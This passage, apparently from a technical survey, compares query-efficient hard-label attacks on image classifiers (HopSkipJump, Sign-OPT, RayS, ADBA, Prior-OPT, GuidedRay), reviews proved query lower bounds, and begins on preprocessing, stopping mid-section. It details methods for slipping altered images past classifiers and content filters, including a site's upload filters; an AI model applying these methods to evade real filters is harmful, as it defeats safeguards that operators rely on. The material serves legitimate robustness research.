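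| Attack | Added technique | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | none | 44.53 | 11.65 | 19.52 |
| Sign-OPT | none | 48.23 | 8.79 | 16.28 |
| QEBA | subspace | 16.54 | 3.66 | 9.25 |
| CGBA-H | subspace, curvature | 15.12 | 4.10 | 11.56 |
| Prior-OPT | two surrogates | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 |
| ARS-OPT | momentum | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 |
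| ARS-OPT-S | momentum, subspace | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 |
| PARS-OPT | momentum, two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 |

After 4,000 queries, QEBA reached a distance of 8.08, smaller than HopSkipJump's after 10,000. The subspace requires no extra knowledge of the target, which makes it the least demanding improvement in the table.

DACES goes further and builds its patterns from as few as 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. In each round it proposes a group of candidate pictures, usually 23, and saves queries by not always testing all of them. While the group is far from the boundary, it tests only the candidate closest to the original. Once that candidate fails, it tests about the best 30%, and near the boundary it tests the whole group. This allows 80% more rounds with the same number of queries.

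### Using the boundary's curvature

CGBA and CGBA-H both search along the semicircle between the current boundary point and the original image. CGBA turns further and further from the current point until an image fails to fool the classifier, then narrows down where the arc crosses the boundary. This works well when the boundary is nearly flat. If the region of images that fool the classifier is narrow, as it often is in targeted attacks, the crossing may be far from the best one. CGBA-H therefore starts with a large turn and halves it until an image succeeds, then runs a binary search along the straight line from that image to the original.

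It is hard to tell from the table how much the semicircle saves, because CGBA-H also uses a subspace. QEBA, which uses a subspace but no semicircle, is slightly behind CGBA-H after 2,000 queries and ahead of it later. The order also reverses between 2,000 and 10,000 queries on Swin Transformer, the second network in the same experiments. So most of CGBA-H's lead over HopSkipJump on these networks probably comes from the subspace.

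### Comparing directions without measuring them

RayS uses most of its queries to measure distances, at about ten queries per binary search. ADBA, the attack by Wang and colleagues, avoids most of these queries because it can determine which of two sign patterns is better without finding the exact distance for either.

Suppose the best pattern so far succeeds at 20 intensity levels, and two new patterns would succeed from 12 and 17 levels upwards. ADBA tests both at 20 levels, and both succeed. It then tests both at 14 levels, where only the first succeeds. After these four queries, ADBA keeps the first pattern with 14 as its new upper limit, without finding the pattern's exact minimum of 12. If both patterns had failed at 20 levels, ADBA would have dropped them after two queries.

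The saving depends on choosing a level that separates the two patterns. If each pattern independently succeeds at the tested level with probability a, exactly one of them succeeds with probability 2a(1 − a). This is 18% for a = 0.9 and peaks at 50% for a = 0.5. The improved version, ADBA-md, therefore tests at the median of a distance distribution that Wang and colleagues estimated in advance. Separating a pair should then take two rounds of two queries on average. The two distances are not really independent, but the measured cost was close to the prediction, at 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison.

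Wang and colleagues tested ADBA-md on six ImageNet networks, with 1,000 images each and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. It succeeded on at least 99.5% of the images within 10,000 queries. The median number of queries ranged from 115 on VGG-19 to 273 on ResNet-50, compared with 295 and 721 for RayS. RayS had also succeeded on nearly every image, so ADBA-md's advantage on these networks is almost entirely that it needs fewer queries.

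### Starting in a better direction

RayS and ADBA both start by changing every pixel value in the same direction, whatever the picture shows. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* instead calculates a starting pattern from the picture, without using any queries. It splits the picture into blocks, measures how much coarse and fine detail they contain, and draws a random pattern with a matching mix. The paper proves that such a pattern aligns better with the signs of the true gradient than a purely random one.

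The same paper also changes which signs the search flips together. When RayS flips a rectangular block, it may correct some signs and make others wrong, so the gains and losses cancel. The new attack groups pixels into coherent regions according to the starting pattern and flips each region as a unit. The paper reports its clearest advantage at low query budgets, where a good start should matter most.

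An attack can also take its starting direction from a surrogate model. Ma and colleagues attacked a surrogate with full access to its gradient, then used the resulting change to the image as the first direction for their attack, Prior-OPT. With one surrogate, this lowered the mean distance on Inception-v4 from 18.1 to 12.2 after 2,000 queries. After 10,000 queries, however, the ordinary start gave a smaller mean distance, 4.0 compared with 4.5.

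### Borrowing a gradient from a surrogate

Prior-OPT also uses the surrogate in every later iteration. The attacker runs a binary search to find where the surrogate's label changes along the current direction, then computes the gradient of the surrogate's scores at that point. Ma and colleagues prove that this gradient is proportional to the slope of the surrogate's boundary distance. These steps require no queries to the target. If the two models have similar boundaries, the slope also points in roughly the right direction for the target.

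Prior-OPT combines its random directions into one, using single-query signs as Sign-OPT does. It then measures on the target how much the boundary distance changes along this combined direction and along each surrogate's direction, and weights the directions accordingly, so a misleading surrogate gets a small weight. These measurements take only a few binary searches per iteration. Prior-Sign-OPT, a variant that needs fewer queries per iteration, uses only signs and gives a surrogate's direction the same weight as any random one, so it makes poor use of a good surrogate.

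For one surrogate whose slope has cosine α with the true slope, the average squared cosine of Prior-OPT's estimate is

α² + (1 − α²) · [2(q − 2)/π + 1] / (d − 1).

With α = 0.1, q = 200 and d = 150,528, the surrogate raises the typical cosine from 0.029 to 0.104. Sign-OPT would need about 2,560 random directions per estimate, instead of 200, to match this without a surrogate. A surrogate gradient can therefore replace thousands of queries even when it is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient.

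A surrogate helps less when its design differs from the target's. Against Swin Transformer, Prior-OPT with the convolutional ResNet-50 as its only surrogate reached a mean distance of 9.6 after 10,000 queries, only slightly below Sign-OPT's 9.9. Adding ConViT, which combines features of convolutional networks and transformers, reduced the distance to 4.9, and using five surrogates reduced it to 2.6. Against the convolutional ResNet-101, surrogates beyond the third helped little.

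In targeted attacks the benefit can disappear. On Inception-v4, Prior-OPT with two surrogates reached 42.6 after 2,000 queries, compared with 65.2 for Sign-OPT (lower is better). After 20,000 queries it had fallen behind, at 18.0 compared with 16.3, while Prior-Sign-OPT with the same surrogates had reached 10.8.

### Adding momentum

ARS-OPT, the attack introduced in *Improving the Convergence Rate*, keeps Sign-OPT's way of collecting signs and changes what happens between estimates. Alongside the current direction θ, it keeps a second vector m that accumulates earlier steps. In each iteration it mixes the two,

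θ̃ = (1 − α)θ + αm,

where α is now a mixing weight between 0 and 1, and estimates the slope at this look-ahead direction θ̃. It uses the estimate to update θ. A few hundred random directions capture only a tiny fraction of the slope on average, so before updating m the attack scales the estimate up to correct for this. PARS-OPT adds surrogate gradients to the same scheme.

For an idealised version of the method, the gap to the best possible distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T iterations, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that the boundary distance is a smooth, convex function of direction, which rules out the local minima that real boundaries can have.

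The effect of momentum varies widely by model and attack type. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, momentum alone (ARS-OPT) gave no improvement, with a distance of 9.30 after 10,000 queries against 8.79 for Sign-OPT. On Swin Transformer, it lowered the distance from 9.90 to 7.21. The largest gain was in targeted attacks on Swin Transformer, where momentum reduced the distance after 20,000 queries from 19.95 to 6.96. Momentum may help most when the search has to cover a long distance or would otherwise get stuck.

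For untargeted attacks with surrogates, PARS-OPT gave the best results. Against a classifier built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, Sign-OPT got below the √(0.001·d) threshold on 19.4% of images within 10,000 queries, and ARS-OPT, which adds momentum, did so on 30.7%. With two surrogates, Prior-OPT reached 73.4% and PARS-OPT, which also uses momentum, reached 78.8%, so the surrogates helped far more than momentum did.

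Combining techniques does not always help. Drawing PARS-OPT's random directions from the 56-by-56 subspace raised its mean distance on Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries from 9.91 to 20.52. But in targeted attacks, ARS-OPT-S, which uses the subspace and no surrogate, performed best on both networks after 20,000 queries.

### Why targeted attacks cost more

After 10,000 queries on Inception-v4, HopSkipJump's mean distance from the original image was 11.7 in untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, and 33.0 in targeted attacks, which require a specific one. For ARS-OPT-S, the mean distances were 3.9 and 15.4. ARS-OPT-S needed more than 20,000 queries in targeted attacks to get as close to the original as it did with 6,000 queries in untargeted attacks.

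Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attack that searches over sign patterns has trouble finding a starting point for a target label, because most patterns never reach that label at any strength. HopSkipJump can start from a photograph that the classifier already gives the target label. *GuidedRay* (2026) derives its sign patterns from such a photograph, called the reference image. Each sign is + where the reference is brighter than the original and − where it is darker. On ImageNet, 10.1% of these patterns reached the target label at some strength, compared with 0.5% of patterns derived from photographs of other classes.

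GuidedRay produces many patterns by rotating, cropping, recolouring or adding noise to the reference. It tests each one with a single query, at the same ℓ2 distance from the original as the altered reference. It then starts an ordinary RayS search from the first pattern that succeeds.

The table gives success rates for targeted attacks on undefended networks, with 1,000 images per data set and one reference image. The ImageNet limit of 0.2 allows every pixel value to change by up to 51 of the 255 intensity levels, which is a large change.

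| Data set, network and ℓ∞ limit | Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 0.03 | HopSkipJump | 3.5% | 8.7% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 0.03 | GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, 0.03 | HopSkipJump | 0.4% | 1.4% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, 0.03 | GuidedRay | 2.3% | 5.3% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121, 0.2 | HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
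| ImageNet, DenseNet-121, 0.2 | GuidedRay | 17.1% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

In untargeted attacks on the same DenseNet-121, GuidedRay succeeded on 93.9% of pictures within 5,000 queries, even with a limit of only 0.03. RayS succeeded on 93.4%, so the new way of starting barely helped in untargeted attacks.

Finding a first pattern was nearly all the difficulty in the targeted ImageNet attacks. With one reference, GuidedRay found a pattern for only 42.0% of pictures, even with 10,000 queries for the search. The complete attack succeeded on 40.2% with 5,000 queries, so an attack that found a pattern nearly always got within the limit.

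Using 30 references raised the success rate on ImageNet after 5,000 queries from 40.2% to 77.4%. The competing attacks received only one reference, though they could also use more. CGBA's targeted attack, for instance, improved considerably when the boundary distance was measured towards several photographs of the target class and the attack started from the closest crossing.

### Networks trained to resist attack

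Adversarial training adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to a network's training data. *GuidedRay* repeated its targeted CIFAR-10 experiment on a network trained this way and on one trained with TRADES, a related method that balances accuracy against resistance to attack. The training method affected success rates at 5,000 queries far more than the choice of attack did. GuidedRay's rate fell from 81.0% to 5.7% on both networks, and HopSkipJump's fell from 51.8% to 1.2% and 1.3%.

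Adversarial training seems to hinder untargeted ℓ2 attacks less. Duwe and colleagues found that HopSkipJump's area under the curve was twice as large on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as on a standard one, and DACES's was 58% larger. The adversarially trained network used 299 by 299 pixel images and the standard one 224 by 224, so image size could account for an increase of about a third, leaving a modest effect for DACES and a larger one for HopSkipJump.

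Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT also did better than their competitors against adversarially trained networks, but they used adversarially trained surrogates. To choose such surrogates, an attacker would have to know or guess what kind of defence the target has.

### What the attacker must already have

Surrogate attacks require the attacker to have a model similar to the target, which is a substantial assumption. In the ImageNet experiments, the attacker could use ready-made networks for the same 1,000 classes as the target. The operator of a private filter may have trained it on pictures and rules that nobody else has, so an attacker would first have to build a model that classifies pictures in roughly the same way. If building it involves labelling pictures by querying the filter, those queries should count towards the total. *GuidedRay* leaves surrogate attacks out of its comparison for this reason,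 and a fair ranking would list attacks with and without surrogates separately.

Reference images are easier to get. In a targeted attack on a 1,000-class network, the attacker needs photographs of the right class that the network labels correctly, and checking each one takes one query. On the gardening site, the filters accept every photograph already published, so collecting thirty takes no queries.

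## Is there a number of queries below which no attack can succeed?

No single number holds for every attack, because an attacker who already has a suitable picture, for example from an accurate surrogate, needs no queries. A query lower bound is a number of queries below which attacks of a stated kind provably cannot succeed. It depends on what the attacker knows at the start and how small the change to the image must be. Proved bounds range from a handful of queries to numbers with thousands of digits.

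### At most one bit per answer

An accept-or-reject answer gives the attacker a full bit of information only if they thought both answers equally likely beforehand. If they were already 99% sure of the answer, it gives them 0.08 bits on average, which is why they learn little from queries far from the decision boundary.

Even if an attack chooses each query based on earlier answers, q yes-or-no answers can form at most 2^q sequences. An attack that makes no random choices always ends with the same picture after the same sequence, so ten queries can lead to at most 1,024 different pictures. If fooling every classifier the attacker might face takes more than 1,024 different pictures, the attack must fail against at least one of them.

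Each answer in a binary search gives a full bit of information, so no method can guarantee the same precision with fewer queries. But these answers only locate the boundary along one line, and they don't help find a direction in which the boundary is closer. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, finding that direction takes most of the queries.

### The direction of a flat boundary

Suppose the boundary is flat and its closest point is at distance h from the original image, along the normal. A direction whose cosine with the normal is c reaches the boundary at distance h/c, so a cosine of 0.5 makes the change twice as large as necessary and a cosine of 0.1 makes it ten times as large.

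HopSkipJump estimates the normal by adding up random directions, each multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the classifier's answer. For a flat boundary, we can calculate the accuracy of this estimate by splitting each direction into a part along the normal and a part perpendicular to it. There are B random directions, each with d entries drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution.

Each answer is the sign of the component along the normal, so multiplying each component by its answer makes it positive. The absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the B components add up to about B√(2/π).

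The part perpendicular to the normal has d − 1 entries, which are independent of the answer. Multiplying them by +1 or −1 leaves them just as random, so they largely cancel when added. Each entry of the sum has a typical size of √B, so the sum has a length of about √(Bd).

Dividing the second length by the first gives the tangent of the angle between the estimate and the true normal, √(πd/2B). The cosine is therefore about

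1 / √(1 + πd/(2B)).

For an input of d = 150,528 dimensions, HopSkipJump's first 100 probes give a gradient estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.02, an angle of almost 89°. Raising the cosine to 0.5 requires B = πd/6 probes, or about 79,000.

The same formula appears in research on the perceptron, a simple classifier with a flat boundary, where a "student" perceptron learns the boundary of a "teacher" from examples the teacher has labelled. *Generalizing with perceptrons in case of structured phase- and pattern-spaces* gives the angle as arccos[1 + π/(2α)]^(−1/2), where α is the number of examples per dimension. Its student uses Hebb's rule, which adds up the examples weighted by their labels, as HopSkipJump does with its probes.

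Hebb's rule does not make the best use of the answers. *Neural Networks* compares it with the perceptron algorithm, which always ends with a boundary that fits every example. When the number of answers per dimension, α, is large, the student's error falls in proportion to 1/√α under Hebb's rule and 1/α under the perceptron algorithm. 100 probes of a full-size image give less than 0.001 answers per dimension, which is too few for this advantage to apply.

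Choosing probes at right angles to one another also helps a little, because no probe partly repeats another. By Ma and colleagues' formula for such probes, about 59,000 are enough for a cosine of 0.5.

To find out how far any method could improve on this, suppose the attacker has no prior knowledge, so every direction is equally likely to be the normal. An estimate is good enough if the normal lies within 60° of it. The directions within 60° of an estimate form a cap on a sphere, and the attack needs enough possible estimates for their caps to cover the whole sphere. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, adapt a result from coding theory to show that covering a sphere in D dimensions with caps of half-angle φ takes at least

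(1/sin φ)^(D−2)

caps. For φ = 60° and D = 150,528, this is about 2^31,237. Since q queries allow at most 2^q estimates, an attack needs at least 31,237 queries to guarantee a cosine of 0.5.

If every normal is equally likely, each missing query halves an attack's maximum chance of success, so an attack that is only 100 queries short succeeds with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Simple averaging therefore uses about 2.5 times as many queries as the information limit for this accuracy. Processing the answers better can reduce the query count by at most that factor, so any larger reduction has to come from prior knowledge or from accepting a less accurate direction.

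### When one region is convex

A flat boundary is an easy case because every answer narrows down the same unknown direction. Nelson and colleagues studied a much larger family of two-label classifiers, those whose reject or accept region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The family includes linear filters, anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere, and groups of linear filters that must all accept an input.

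Their paper calls unwanted inputs "positive", which corresponds to "rejected" here. As in Lowd and Meek's spam problem, the attacker starts with one rejected and one accepted example and looks for an accepted point whose cost is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible. Here that factor is 1 + ε, the rejected example is the original, and the cost is the perturbation size in some norm. The classifier is fixed and deterministic, and the attacker may query any point in the space.

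The attacker keeps a lower bound C⁺ and an upper bound C⁻ on that lowest cost, and repeatedly tests their geometric mean, √(C⁺C⁻). The number of steps this binary search takes is

L = ⌈log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) )⌉,

where the outer brackets mean rounding up. If the bounds start 100-fold apart and the attacker wants to come within 10% of the lowest cost, L is 6. Each step may take many queries, because the attacker has to find out whether any point at the tested cost is accepted.

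#### Convex reject region, ℓ1 cost

The ℓ1 cost is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values. Points with an ℓ1 cost of at most C form a diamond with 2 × D corners, where D is the number of values. Each corner differs from the original image in only one value.

In two dimensions, with the original at (0, 0), the points within an L1 distance of 4 form a diamond with corners (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4). If the classifier rejects all four corners, it must reject the whole diamond, because the reject region is convex. The point (1, 3), for example, lies on the line between (4, 0) and (0, 4). In D dimensions, 2 × D queries, one per corner, are enough to find out whether the classifier accepts anything within a given L1 distance.

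Repeating this test for each step of the binary search takes at most 2D·L queries. The search can also drop some directions. If one corner is accepted at some cost and another is rejected, convexity ensures the rejected direction contains no accepted point at a lower cost.

Nelson and colleagues also give a search that takes ⌈√L⌉ steps along one direction before checking the others at the resulting lower bound. If the classifier rejects all the others, the gap between the bounds shrinks by several steps at once. If it accepts one of them, at least one direction drops out. This search takes at most

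L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1) · 2D

queries. For a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture, D is 3,072, and with L = 6 the limit is 43,014 queries. The simpler search has a better guarantee in this example, 36,864, and the refinement pays off only when L is 8 or more.

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) explains why it makes sense to mix the two ways of searching. Their worst cases are similar but occur on opposite shapes of reject region. Searching all directions together works well when the region is much longer in some directions than in others, and searching them one after another works well when it is round.

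No method can guarantee success with fewer than D queries, or fewer than L if L is larger. With fewer than D rejected points, the smallest convex region containing them has no thickness, just as two points in a plane define only a line. The real reject region could then be so thin that an accepted point lies at the lower bound C⁺. A second classifier could give the same answers to the same queries while rejecting everything up to C⁻. No single point is near-optimal for both classifiers, so the attacker cannot know which point to choose. In the example with D = 3,072, the simpler search comes within a factor of 12 of this limit.

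These numbers do not apply directly to images, because the proof requires that the attacker can query points outside the valid pixel range. A corner at an ℓ1 distance of 5 changes one pixel value by 5, but pixel values run only from 0 to 1.

#### Convex reject region, ℓ2 cost

With straight-line distance, the worst case is far harder. A filter could reject every picture within distance R of the original and accept everything farther away. A second filter could be the same except for a flat cut that brings the boundary to distance R/2 from the original at its closest point. Its reject region would still be convex.

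Only queries in the piece that the cut removes can distinguish the two filters. Seen from the original, that piece covers a cap with a half-angle of 60°, because cos 60° = 1/2. A rejected query can rule out only those dents whose centres lie within 60° of it. To be sure that R is within a factor of two of the smallest distance, the attack has to rule out dents everywhere, so its queries must cover the whole sphere with caps. For a factor of 1 + ε, Nelson and colleagues prove that this takes at least

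[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D−2)/2)

queries in the worst case. For a factor of two, this is (4/3)^((D−2)/2), which is more than 10^191 for a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture.

The number of caps is the same as in the calculation for a flat boundary. When the boundary is flat, a well-chosen query can rule out about half of the possible normals, so the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of caps. A dent affects only the answers inside its own cap, so an attack on a dented boundary needs about one query per cap.

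The table compares the two cases for d = 150,528. The column for averaged probes uses the cosine formula and leaves out the queries for binary searches.

| Distance reached, relative to the smallest possible | Flat boundary, information limit | Flat boundary, averaged random probes | Convex reject region, worst-case minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 31,000 | 79,000 | over 10^9,403 |
| 10 times | 1,100 | 2,400 | over 10^328 |
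| 100 times | 11 | 24 | 1,900 |

If an attack must come within √D, or 388, times the smallest distance, the worst-case minimum is two queries. The simple search over 2D single-value changes is also guaranteed to reach about this precision.

The theorem limits how close an attack can get to the smallest possible change, but it does not stop the attack from succeeding. In the example with the dent, the attacker can get past the filter at distance R in any direction, so finding a successful image is easy if the allowed perturbation size is at least R. The attack faces an exponential search only if the allowed size is between R/2 and R, because then only changes that reach the dent succeed.

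For ℓ∞, the proof uses the sign patterns that RayS searches. To guarantee a change within 50% of the smallest possible, the attack has to query enough patterns that every possible pattern agrees with at least one of them on two thirds of its signs. For a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture, that takes about 2^251 queries. The exponential bound covers factors below 2, while the known efficient search guarantees only a factor of about D. Nelson and colleagues did not settle the range in between.

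#### Convex accept region

If the accept region is convex, the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum. The straight line from any accepted image to the best accepted image stays inside the region, and moving along it lowers the objective.

Nelson and colleagues use an existing random-walk method to test whether the accept region contains a point at or below a given cost. From an accepted point, the walk picks a random line, finds the part of it that the classifier accepts, and jumps to a random place on that part. After about D³ steps, the walk yields one point drawn uniformly at random from the region. About D such points are enough to estimate the region's centre. The attack then cuts the region through this centre and discards the side that cannot contain a lower-cost point, which leaves at most two thirds of the volume with high probability. The attack needs about D cuts to determine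 whether the region contains a point at or below the given cost.

Multiplying these gives about D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof requires the searched part of the accept region to be bounded and to contain a small ball. The attack can ensure the first condition by ignoring points much farther from the original image than its starting example. It cannot ensure the second, which fails if the accept region has no thickness. The result holds only with high probability.

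The method works for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ as well as ℓ1, so the worst case grows polynomially instead of exponentially. The method is still impractical as an attack, because for D = 3,072, D⁵ is about 2.7 × 10¹⁷, even without the constants and logarithms.

In a deep network, neither region has to be convex, so these search methods are not guaranteed to work. The exponential lower bounds still hold for any larger family of classifiers that includes the balls with dents, but they apply to the hardest member of the family, which a trained network may not resemble.

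### Counting what the answers can distinguish

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, study a different problem, in which an attacker with unlimited computing power faces a classifier trained on a random sample of data. The attacker knows the correct label of every point, the data distribution and the training method, but not the sample or any random choices made during training. If the attacker knew these too, it could rebuild the classifier and find every adversarial example without any queries.

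The attacker makes q queries, then commits to a rule that moves every point by at most ε and can make no more queries. This resembles an attacker who queries a target to build a surrogate and then works only with the surrogate. The attack succeeds if its rule causes at least half as many errors as the best possible rule for that classifier. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attack succeeds with probability at least 99% over the random training samples.

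Let P be the largest probability with which any one fixed rule succeeds against a randomly trained classifier, and let κ be the failure probability that the definition allows, here 1%. The lower bound is

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/P).

Głuch and Urbanke prove it by drawing the attack as a tree of questions and measuring entropy, but counting answer sequences gives the same result:

1. After q yes-or-no answers there are at most 2^q sequences, and each leads to one rule.
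2. Each rule succeeds against a randomly trained classifier with a probability of at most P.
3. The attack can succeed only if at least one of its 2^q rules would succeed, so its total probability of success is at most 2^q · P.
4. This probability must be at least 1 − κ, so 2^q ≥ (1 − κ)/P. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

If the best fixed rule succeeds against one classifier in a million, for example, the attacker needs at least log₂(990,000) queries, which rounds up to 20. Large guarantees are hard to obtain because the bound grows only logarithmically. The argument gives a bound of 1,000 queries only if no fixed rule succeeds with probability above about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

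By this argument, the minimum number of queries is higher for classifiers whose errors are hard to predict from the training method alone. The limit for a flat boundary is a special case of the same counting argument, where the "rule" is an estimate of the boundary's normal and P is the fraction of the sphere that one cap covers.

#### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new point the label of the closest training point. Głuch and Urbanke test it on two parallel lines of length m in a plane, a distance z apart, with one class on each line. The training sample has 2m random points. The classifier makes errors where the sample leaves a long gap on one line, so that the closest training point is on the other.

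For changes of up to z/10, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to m. The proof covers attackers who want close to the maximum number of errors, not just half of it. The gaps are scattered along the lines, and a query at one place gives no information about distant gaps, so the attacker has to examine many places separately.

A classifier that separates the same two lines with a straight boundary gives much less protection. Two binary searches find two points on the boundary, and these determine the whole line regardless of the size of the training sample.

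The nearest-neighbour result concerns attacks on the entire data set. An attacker who wants to change the label of one particular point needs to search only around that point, so the number of queries per point may stay small. The image attacks in the earlier experiments have this narrower aim.

#### Quadratic networks

The second example uses points on two spheres in d dimensions, which have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. A quadratic network, a small neural network whose hidden units square their inputs, learns an ellipsoid as the boundary between them. In an earlier experiment that Głuch and Urbanke cite, a network trained on a million points in 500 dimensions had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, yet moving points by about 0.18 was enough to cause errors on half of them.

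Głuch and Urbanke prove that an attack on a simplified model of such a network needs a number of queries proportional to d, and they give an attack that achieves this. The model replaces the network's actual errors with one randomly rotated cap that covers 1% of a sphere. The attacker has to find the cap's direction, which is much like finding the normal of a flat boundary. Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack, because its errors have a more complicated shape. The real network is unlikely to be harder by more than another factor of d, since about d² numbers describe an ellipsoid completely.

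#### Accurate classifiers

The counting argument also connects accuracy to query cost. Suppose a classifier's ordinary error rate is at most δ, while an attacker who knew it fully could cause errors on at least a share η of points. Suppose also that no point near the data is especially easy to get wrong, so that a random training sample leads to an error there with a probability of at most Cδ. Głuch and Urbanke prove that an attacker then needs at least

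log₂(η/(3Cδ))

queries. The reason is that a fixed rule moves points to places where errors are rare on average, so it seldom causes many errors.

Even an extremely accurate classifier gets only a small guarantee. With δ = 10⁻²⁰, η = 0.5 and C = 1, the bound is 64 queries. With an error rate of 20%, which is more typical for classifiers of natural photographs, the bound is below one query even if η is 1.

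A defender can also make the errors less predictable by adding secret random choices to the classifier. Głuch and Urbanke describe a general method that at most doubles the error rate. The number of queries it guarantees is proportional to s/(ε√d), where s is the separation between the classes and ε is the size of change allowed. To force k queries, ε must therefore be about k√d times smaller than s, so the method protects only against tiny changes.

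### Why measured attacks need far fewer queries

#### Smoother boundaries

The exponential worst case depends on a dent that has no effect on the answers anywhere else. Experiments suggest that trained networks are easier to search. Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with attacks on CIFAR-10 that have full access to the gradient. The Carlini and Wagner attack, one of these, reached an average ℓ2 distance of 0.33 in targeted attacks. HopSkipJump's median was 0.41 after 5,000 queries and 0.21 after 20,000 on one network. HopSkipJump therefore got about as close using only labels, although both kinds of attack could have missed the same dents.

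Chen and colleagues conjecture that the number of queries depends on the number of dimensions and the smoothness of the boundary. Their results for untargeted ℓ2 attacks allow a rough check of this conjecture. The last column of the table shows how much the distance would fall if the boundary were flat and the attack used all its queries for one estimate of the normal. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the networks for the other two data sets are ResNets.

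| Data set | Values per picture | Median distance, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | Fall from 5,000 to 20,000 | Fall predicted for a flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 | 11% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 38% | 21% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 | 63% | 48% |

The flat-boundary formula gets the order right. 5,000 queries amount to more than six per dimension on MNIST, where the search is nearly finished, but only one per 30 dimensions on ImageNet. The measured distances fall faster than the formula predicts, possibly because the boundary looks flatter as the attack approaches the original image and takes shorter steps.

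#### Prior knowledge

The limit of 31,000 queries assumes that every direction is equally likely, but the best change to a natural picture is usually fairly smooth. If the normal lay entirely in the subspace of 56-by-56-pixel patterns, which has 9,408 dimensions, the information limit for a cosine of 0.5 would drop to about 2,000 queries, and averaging random probes would take about 4,900.

Actual savings can be much smaller, because part of the normal lies outside the subspace. Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Hard-label Manifolds* that, against networks trained to resist attack, searching such a subspace improved query efficiency by up to 28% for HopSkipJump and 76% for Sign-OPT. The altered images were also up to twice as close to natural ones on the measure used. Garcia and colleagues argue that a classifier's gradients contain information about what its training images look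 like, and that a search in fewer dimensions picks up more of it.

A surrogate model is another source of prior knowledge, and it can help even when its gradient is only slightly aligned with the true gradient. Ma and colleagues prove that adding one surrogate makes Prior-OPT's estimate better than Sign-OPT's if the cosine between the two gradients is more than about √(2/(πd)). For d = 150,528 this is 0.002, which is the average absolute cosine between a random direction and the true gradient.

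How the attack uses the answers still matters. Prior-Sign-OPT weights all its directions equally, so even when the surrogate's gradient is exactly right, an estimate from 50 directions in total has a cosine similarity of only 1/√50, or about 0.14, with the true gradient. A one-bit answer is enough to choose between two opposite directions, but not to decide how much weight each direction should get.

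#### Weaker goals

Most experiments allow changes much larger than the smallest possible one. The better of the two gradient-based attacks that Brendel and colleagues ran on ResNet-50 reached a median equivalent to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.11 for a full-size image. Debenedetti and colleagues stopped their ℓ2 attacks at a median distance of 10, more than 90 times as far. The two experiments used different images and possibly different trained weights, so the ratio is approximate.

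If the boundary were flat and 0.11 away, a random direction would typically reach it at a distance of about 41. To reach it at a distance of 10, a direction would need a cosine of only about 0.01 with the boundary's normal. The information limit for finding such a direction is a minimum of about a dozen queries, and averaging random probes would take fewer than 30, plus a few binary searches.

HopSkipJump needed 1,752 queries for this goal and used few of them for binary searches. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from boundaries that are not flat over such long distances and from how the attack divides its probes between iterations. The information limit for a goal this weak is so low that it does not rule out attacks that need far fewer queries.

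## What changes when images are processed before they are classified?

A system that crops, shrinks or compresses an upload x before classifying it returns f(t(x)), where t is the preprocessing stage and f is the classifier. If t turns two different uploads into the same processed image, both get the same label, a property called invariance. An attack that doesn't account for invariance wastes queries, and part of the change it is allowed to make to the image, on differences that t removes before classification.

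### Different uploads, same processed picture

Nearest-neighbour resizing shrinks an image by keeping some pixels and discarding the rest. Going from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 keeps about one pixel in 21, and changing the others has no effect on the label. Quantisation rounds pixel values to fewer levels. With 4 bits per value there are 16 levels, so about 17 neighbouring intensities round to the same level.

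Resizing methods that blend several pixels also turn different pictures into the same output, because the output contains fewer numbers than the input. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) studied the resizing in current vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. When bicubic resizing halves a picture's width, adding 1, −3, 3 and −1 levels to four suitably placed neighbouring columns leaves the output identical to the last bit. The researchers found such patterns for 17 of the 20 configurations they examined, and proved that their construction cannot produce one for the other three.

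If a query differs from an earlier one only in details that t removes, it gets the same answer and the attacker learns nothing. Such queries are rare. More often, a random probe changes some details that survive t and many that do not, so the attacker learns less from each answer about the direction being tested.

### A crop from 256 to 224 pixels

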